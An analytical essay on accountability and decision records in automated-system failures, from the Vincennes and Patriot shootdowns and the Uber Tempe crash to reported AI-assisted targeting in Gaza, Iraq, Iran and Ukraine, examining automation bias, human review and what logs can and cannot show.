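Before he fired, Rogers heard warnings that the aircraft was descending, so false memories can't explain them. The information coordinator testified that he had reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at nine, when the missiles were leaving. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty's report suggests that the coordinator may have misread the display, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty consulted after the hearings suggested "scenario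 fulfilment", meaning that the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

A recording of his words could have ruled out at least one of these explanations. The ship recorded its outside radio channels, but the list of recorded channels does not include the internal circuit he was using. The inquiry therefore had an excellent record of the aircraft, but only testimony about what he said that led Rogers to misjudge it.

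### Where the F-14 came from

An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent Mode III code 6760 throughout, but the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

He was using a device that queried one area at a time. The area did not follow an aircraft when he selected it on the screen, so he had to move the area by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner was well on its way to the ship, but the device was still querying the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much further than normal.

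The tapes contain no Mode II code for the airliner, but this does not prove that the supervisor imagined it, because the system recorded a reading from his device only after matching it to a track. The entry that would have explained the mistake was missing, so investigators had to infer the reading's probable source from the device's settings and the weather.

The recordings also did not establish who first mentioned an F-14. Several people thought they had heard it from the ship's signals intelligence room, and Fogarty thought they were probably right. The room's staff denied it. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior at US Central Command, considered the point secondary, because the supervisor's report had made the identification authoritative regardless of who said it first.

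The official report gives little support to a Lawfare article's claim that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions, was a primary cause of the shootdown. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. A person supplied the label "F-14", and another operator attached it to the track on the large screen. Anyone who looked up then saw a colleague's guess displayed alongside accurate radar data. If the screen had also shown the label's source, they would have known that it rested on one supervisor's reading.

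### Which actions investigators could trace to a console

For most consoles, analysts could reconstruct every button pressed and what the operator's screen had shown. From 06:52 the missile supervisor asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles. The system rejected the requests because the anti-air coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" or "assign", and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

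These entries show that the lock between the two positions worked, and they fit Crist's view that the coordinator's inexperience had weakened the team. According to the report's summary, the order to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft came at 06:52, as it reached 20 miles. But the console data show no such radar assigned to it until after Rogers had turned the key, which the narrative of the engagement obscures.

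Analysts could not extract the data from the display system that the captain, the tactical action officer and the air-warfare adviser used, so the inquiry had to rely on testimony about what they had selected on their screens. The first two were the people allowed to release weapons, and the adviser was the man whose advice Rogers trusted most. The adviser recalled that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist criticised him for not glancing at his readout, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The criticism is probably fair, but it relies on the adviser's own admission.

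The room's design made such a glance more important. The large screens could not show height, and they drew the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was about three miles from the centreline, which Rogers thought suspicious because the commercial flights he had seen kept to it.

Track numbers may have caused further confusion. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474, but the system changed the number to 4131 when it matched the track with a report from another American ship, USS Sides. Three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes selected the old number for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 in the ship's later report. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and Fogarty found that the airliner's track never crossed over with another.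 But a log is easy to misread if its object numbers can be reused within minutes.

### Judging Rogers by what he had been told

The rules of engagement required positive identification before an attack, unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. They also stated that captains need not absorb a first attack. Fogarty found that Rogers had complied with the rules, "based upon the information presented" to him.

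The result of conformance checking here depends on which log is used. A log of what Rogers heard would show a fighter diving at his ship and ignoring warnings, which is strong evidence of hostile intent. A log of what Aegis recorded would show an unidentified aircraft climbing inside a civilian corridor. That aircraft was also heading for the ship during a gunfight and not answering warnings, so a captain might still have judged it hostile, but on much weaker evidence. Fogarty's choice to use what Rogers heard is right for deciding whether to punish Rogers but wrong for deciding whether the ship as a whole worked, because the false reports came from the ship.

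A log would also show that the ships had met the requirement to warn, though possibly nobody on the airliner heard the warnings. The ships broadcast nine, five of them on a military frequency that commercial aircraft were not expected to answer. The other four were on the international distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during his climb. One warning addressed an "Iranian F-14". Others gave a course and speed but no transponder code, so a pilot could not easily tell that they were meant for him.

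USS Sides, 18 miles away, had the same aircraft on its radar. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight and telling their tactical action officer, who didn't remember being told. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. He was right, but his decision was also easier because the airliner was not flying towards his ship.

The record of the seven-minute flight is also not enough to settle every question about the rules. The Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, which the rules allowed only in pursuit of attackers who still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty accepted that the gunboats posed such a threat, because they had fired on the ship's helicopter and then approached the ship.

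### Who was held accountable

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. He said Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal share. Crist had criticised the crew more than either of them, and he reported in his endorsement that one officer had received an administrative censure. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn, according to a memo in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The officer's name is blacked out in the memo, but it was probably Commander Lustig, who had been faulted for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

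In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranians killed, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. No officer was formally blamed.

The official conclusions warrant some caution because the armed forces were investigating themselves. John Buche, a State Department official, recalled in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was "in full damage-control mode". The official emphasis on stress also directs attention to individual minds, whereas a 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* reanalysed the evidence by organisational factors. Much in the official report supports that approach. For example, Rogers had moved the air-defence duties between positions, and in Crist's view the change removed a second check on the reports that misled him. Crist nevertheless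 called it a sound tactical decision whose effect Rogers could not have foreseen.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system tracks flying objects and classifies them automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the aircraft for an identification code and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The rules let them fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and they did, killing both airmen.

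The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| Design and equipment | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have; the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit did not display |
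| Procedure | The rules of engagement did not protect friendly aircraft from misclassification; the battery lacked one set of identification codes and worked largely alone; route planning took no account of where Patriot missiles could reach; instructions for flying without a transponder were misleading |
| Crew | Doctrine and training taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |

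Even the last group concerns how the army had prepared the crew, not what any member did wrong. A role-based log of the launch would show authorised people following a valid procedure. To find the error, an inquiry would have to identify who chose the classification criteria, much as the drone team's inquiry would have to identify the engineer who set the 0.80 threshold. The British summary does not name that person or office.

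British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. They established that the battery's equipment for querying encrypted codes had worked throughout, but found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered a query at any point in its mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, which could mean either that the transponder was working at take-off or that nobody had checked this aircraft. The board concluded that a power failure was the most likely explanation.

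The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, examined the Patriot's performance throughout the war. It counted three friendly-fire incidents: a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another Patriot shootdown destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The board found that it often had too little data to determine the exact causes. It blamed an identification system already known to perform badly in exercises, poor data sharing between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit this war.

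Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the computer misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms for nine real missiles, and crews trained to trust the screen would be wrong in nearly a third of their engagements. The US Army Research Laboratory put the actual share at 18%, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven engagements.

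The two countries thus agreed on much of the design problem but looked for different remedies in their own forces. The British board wanted closer coordination of airspace and research into the Tornado's transponder, and its reviewing commander wanted a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The American board wanted crews to have more control over what a battery did. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skills in following other air traffic had atrophied because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. More control would help such crews only if they regained those skills. Experiments on deference can test whether people are able to act as an independent check on a machine.

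### What would have happened otherwise

An error caused a shootdown only if the shootdown would not have happened without it, and recordings can't show what would have happened. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all had the same tapes. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe considered it unlikely that the report had settled the matter.

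Crowe considers each error separately, so his argument does not show that Rogers would still have fired if none had occurred. He reasons that without the Mode II code, the aircraft would still have been unidentified and assumed hostile. He also argues that being in an air corridor proved little, since an attacker might use one as cover, and that even a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Each point is plausible, but several weak signs can be decisive together even if none is decisive alone. Removing all the errors at once is more informative. Rogers would then have faced a climbing aircraft in a civilian corridor with no military code, and an officer beside him suggesting that it was an airliner. He might still have fired, because the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer.

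Some of these questions have firmer answers in the Patriot case. The system classified aircraft by programmed criteria, so engineers could in principle run the Tornado's recorded flight path through the same software with narrower criteria and see whether the classification changed. The British board judged that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the engagement, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. It is harder to say whether a crew taught to fire early would have waited, and rerunning the software would not show that.

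## The Tempe crash: a complete record and a disputed allocation of blame

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber to supervise the software, was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. The car logged its software's classifications to a tenth of a second while a camera filmed Vasquez's face, whereas the Vincennes inquiry had only testimony about what the captain's advisers looked at and said.

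### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign fault. This timeline, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the software's log with the cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
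| About 6 | 44 | – | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | "Other"; expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle; expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle; expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
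| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle; expected to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle; expected to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; braking delay begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends; alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
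| 0.02 | 39.0 | Switches off | Takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

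By the time the software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. In such emergencies the software held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

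The discarded positions probably mattered more than the delay, even though the delay looks worse in the log. Uber also limited how abruptly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the logged speed suggests that braking without the delay, but within those limits, would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or mid 30s. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep earlier positions and allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

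### One operator and few checks

Uber's procedure required the operator to watch the road and the software, with hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. She had to take control in an emergency and note unusual events on a tablet. Company policy banned phone use. The three-week training included practice with pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, so Uber had prepared its operators for a hazard that its software did not account for.

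Vasquez was also the only remaining safeguard. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

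Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator and recorded events on a laptop. Uber removed this position after installing the tablet, which it said made recording simple enough for one person. The change also let Uber run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denied that cost was a factor. The second employee's formal job was to record events, but that person could also spot a hazard or notice the operator looking at a phone.

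Supervisors could check compliance by watching the cabin video, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell what share of checks found one. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked her to take one. A police officer who examined her at the scene saw no sign of impairment.

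The experience of one dismissed operator, Adam Caplinger, suggests why such reviews were necessary. On his first day alone, he took a photo at a red light and reported himself. The video then showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, wrote to executives and company lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in each car, Wired reports.

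### What the Board found and what the courts did

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed failings by Uber, Herzberg and Arizona as contributing factors.

| Party | NTSB finding | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: distracted by her personal phone | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
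| Uber | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against inattention | No criminal charge; settlements with the family |
| Herzberg | Contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | – |
| Arizona | Contributed through its transport department's insufficient oversight of testing | Her daughter's negligence suit against the state ended in dismissal |

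The decision on whether to charge Uber went to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or thought the evidence was too weak. She returned the rest of the case to the local prosecutors. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in July 2023 (Newsday, 2023). According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the court could reclassify her conviction as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

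Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. Fortune (2018) noted that the first settlement let Uber avoid a possible court precedent on who is liable for such a crash. The family received money sooner than they would have through a trial, but no civil court examined Uber's decisions.

### What the recordings left open

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. On her previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

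The camera could not record what she was looking at. Before the trip, it had filmed her putting a phone in the bottom of the console, which was out of its view. Police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu, which first sent them another customer's data by mistake, according to Quartz. The correct records showed that a talent show was streaming to her personal phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had visually distracted her the whole time.

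Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at Uber's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction or alert at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been monitoring work messages on her work phone, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. They said she was only listening to the television show. The streaming record does not contradict this, because it shows what was playing and not whether anyone was watching. Her changing explanation weakens the defence, but the record does not prove which screen she was looking at. She was not watching the road on either account, but the difference matters for blame. Watching the show would have been her own choice, whereas reading work messages would raise the question of whether Uber expected its lone operators to do so while the car was moving.

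The video of the road caused a different mistake by making the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief said the day after the crash that the collision would have been hard to avoid. But investigators who visited the site at night could see much farther than the video showed. Polk also thought the video probably misrepresented events and asked for an expert to analyse it. The NTSB later estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

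### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares an operator with limited control to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports blamed operators for making it worse, although their control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

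Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

Vasquez had more control than the people in either case. She could see the road and had a working brake. She knew the phone rule, and Uber had trained her for this kind of hazard. Many of her colleagues accepted that preventing crashes was their job. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photo at work, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his. It is fair to blame an employee for neglecting her single essential duty when her employer has given her the means to perform it.

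The opposing argument starts from how badly people perform that duty. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times, and on the night of the crash the software had asked her to take over only once in 39 minutes. Google had seen the same problem in 2013, when employees who were supposed to supervise its test cars typed on their phones and some fell asleep. It ended the experiment within weeks. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, an expert on human vision, objects that the NTSB recognised this loss of vigilance as inevitable but still named Vasquez as the probable cause.

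Green's objection counts strongly against Uber's reliance on a lone operator, but it does not fully excuse Vasquez. Although her attention was likely to wander on such a route, she did not have to keep a phone in the console. However, she had no power to restore the second operator, turn on Volvo's automatic braking or make the software warn her earlier. Uber's choices on these matters determined how much harm a few seconds of inattention could do.

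Elish's idea therefore fits the criminal case better than the NTSB's investigation. The technology did draw criticism, since much of the NTSB's report concerned Uber's poor safety management. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its Tempe operation. But only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. She deserved some blame, but many others had contributed to the failure.

### Decisions with no matching entry

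The recordings made Vasquez's part unusually easy to prove. Prosecutors had a timed video of her looking away, but no comparable evidence of individual managers' and engineers' decisions:

| Decision | Trace in the crash recordings | What an inquiry would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Discard earlier positions after each new classification | The repeated changes in Herzberg's predicted path | Who approved this design, and whether anyone tested it on people crossing outside crosswalks |
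| Delay emergency braking | Two entries: the delay's start at 1.2 seconds before impact and its end at 0.2 | Who accepted the risk, and how common false alarms were |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | No activity from Volvo's system | Who decided that an operator was an adequate substitute |
| Use one operator | An empty passenger seat | Who approved the change, and what objections they had heard |
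| Review cabin video only rarely | None | Who set the frequency of checks, and how many took place |

Uber may have the missing names in its files, but the NTSB report attributes these decisions to the company. People chose each of these arrangements and could have changed them, so this isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. A role-based log of the whole test programme would record the name and role of whoever approved single-operator testing, and the risk assessment they used.

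Investigators also relied on Uber to interpret its own software. They could check the car's speed against Volvo's separate recorders, but these did not contain the software's classifications. At a meeting three days after the crash, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had detected Herzberg and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. A technical manager later phoned the lead detective to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame. The manager described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Wired found little sign that the call affected the investigation.

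### Recording duties since the crash

In 2018, federal guidance listed data recording as one of 12 voluntary safety topics, and Arizona did not require a permit for a test car with a person inside. Investigators had such detailed data largely because Uber used the data to develop its software.

Regulators have since introduced several recording and reporting duties. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, requires cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The United States does not apply this regulation. In 2021 its road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving was active within the previous 30 seconds, though it relaxed the order in 2025. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule requiring event recorders in ordinary cars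 to cover the 20 seconds before a crash, up from 5.

In Tempe, a UN-type recorder would have shown that the software was driving until Vasquez took the wheel. An ordinary event recorder would have shown the car's speed and braking. Neither would have been required to record the software's changing classifications or where Vasquez was looking. A crash report to NHTSA would not have been required to name the manager who approved testing with one operator.

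## Military targeting with AI: what is recorded in Gaza, Iraq, Iran and Ukraine

In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB had the car's software log and a video of its operator, and it published its findings from both. Armed forces keep most of their targeting records secret, so outsiders learn about AI in recent strikes mainly from leaks, official statements and wreckage.

In Gaza, Iraq and Iran, software has suggested targets and people have approved the attacks. In Ukraine, people have launched drones that then flew to the target on their own.

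| Strikes | What the software did | What people did | Records known to exist | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | Marked people and buildings | Intelligence officers approved targets; commanders judged proportionality | The database of suspects | Israeli military |
| Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | Searched imagery for possible threats | Unnamed US personnel approved targets | An internal investigation of one death | US military |
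| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Recommended the site, according to leaks | Unnamed US personnel approved it | Target database, analyst's note, interviews | Pentagon |
| Near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | Selected targets within an area | Unnamed people chose the area and launched | None published | Unknown |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | Steered towards a type of target | Unnamed Russian operators chose the type and launched | Forensic analysis of the drone | Main findings are public |

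### Lavender and Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings for Israel's military to attack. By December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said that AI had selected many of them, and that Gospel found enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

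In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender, an AI system that marks people as targets, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, Democracy Now! reported. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked each person or examining the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer said people acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target just to make sure that it was a man.

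The Israeli military, the IDF, told the Guardian that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination even when the people bound by it spend only 20 seconds on a target. The military's access records, if it kept them, could show whether analysts examined targets independently. An analyst who checked only the target's sex would have opened one entry and approved the target moments later, whereas one who examined the target independently would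 have opened other intelligence files first. Opening a file does not prove that anyone read it, but an approval with no other file opened would be strong evidence against an independent examination.

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. At five minutes per name, ten officers would need about eight weeks. An army of Israel's size could therefore have made longer checks, though they would have slowed the bombing in the first weeks.

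A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list came home, often to his family. A record of the approval alone would show who accepted the man as a target, but not why the military bombed his home at night. Explaining that would also require a record of the alert and of who decided to act on it.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and approximations. An officer who spent an hour reviewing a target could still be wrong if every file contained the same faulty data. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless Israel opens its systems to them. The reports of the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the general permission still rely on unnamed officers.

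According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, the approval procedure was inadequate for the pace of the war if the officers are right, and adequate but too poorly documented to withstand independent review if the military is right.

### Project Maven and a death in Al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after an attack in Jordan killed three of its service members. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said computer vision had helped find targets. BNN Bloomberg called her comments the strongest known confirmation that the US military used AI to identify targets it then hit. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets.

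One strike hit a parked car in Al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. It sent his family a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars, which documents civilian deaths in war, carried out the investigation jointly with the Independent.

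The investigators asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. CENTCOM therefore could not say whether it had used AI in a strike it had already investigated.

The second answer makes the first very weak evidence, because finding no sign of AI matters only if the records would have mentioned it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target.

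The answers also don't show that AI selected the car. Moore was describing the whole wave of strikes, and an informant or a drone crew may have found this target without Maven. The US has accepted responsibility for the death, but AI's role in it is an inference.

Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, according to Airwars. The people checking its output also have to work fast. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the US agency responsible for Maven, said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, and that the software could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

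Investigators could have answered their question with a single link between two entries. PROV, the data model that Allied IMPACT used to record decisions, would show that the entry for the target was derived from the entry for the software's detection. Whitworth's agency has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, but the label helps an inquiry only if it stays with the target. Suppose an analyst sees a labelled detection, confirms it on drone video and enters the target under her own name. The target file then correctly lists the analyst and the video but doesn't show that AI was used.

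The record also has to show which program acted at which step, and what the next person did with its output. A box marked "AI used: yes" would not be enough, because it would not distinguish software that first drew attention to the car from software that ranked it above 200 other targets or software that estimated the harm to bystanders.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. That standard is lower than the one required for a criminal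 conviction.

In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that an early Pentagon finding attributed the strike on a school in Iran to a US "targeting error". The Pentagon opened a further investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not published the results by late October. Most of what is known about AI's part comes from people who described the inquiry to Bloomberg anonymously.

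According to these sources, an intelligence analyst noticed years before the war that the supposed military site had changed. Shafirko (2026) reports in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, on the website of Russian state television, that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Commanders never received the information. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), also summarising Bloomberg, adds that the military did not update its satellite images in time.

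According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the target database still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built around Maven, recommended it among the sites for the first day. In Bloomberg's account, some CENTCOM personnel trusted the recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts.

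If this account is right, a log that covered only the day of the strike might look like this:

| Reported step | Role | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the site had changed | Intelligence analyst | Nothing, because the note was in another tool |
| Keeping the old description | Whoever maintained the database | A valid entry for a military facility |
| Recommending the site | Maven Smart System | The recommendation and its time |
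| Accepting the recommendation | CENTCOM personnel | Names, roles and times |
| Assessing harm to civilians | Civilian-harm specialists | Nothing |

An inquiry could find every required step in this log and nobody acting outside their role. The last row counts as a violation only if the procedure required an assessment by those specialists. The first row is the most useful to the inquiry because it shows that someone in the US government knew enough to prevent the attack. Investigators had to search beyond the system that produced the target to find that row.

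The false description came from a database that people maintained, so a slower staff without Maven might have attacked the school too. The case against the software is that it encouraged misplaced trust and cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, when the extra time might have let someone look at a recent photograph. Investigators could test the claim about trust by checking how many of Maven's recommendations the same staff rejected that day, and why. If they rejected almost none, their approval was probably a weak check, though a list of obvious military bases would also produce few rejections.

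The record would also have to show which program made the recommendation. According to Airwars, the Maven Smart System uses several programs, including Anthropic's language model Claude. "Recommended by Maven" would not show whether an image detector had misidentified the building or another program had repeated the database entry.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account also describes people making the decisions with Maven's help. But nobody has published the name or role of the person who approved the target.

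Associated Press (2026) quoted a US official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

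*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such software might have detected a schoolyard if it compared each database entry with recent images, but it would have confirmed the mistake if it checked entries only against that database.

### Drones without a pilot in Ukraine

When a drone finds its own target, humans make their decisions earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases that became public in 2026. In one, from 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area.

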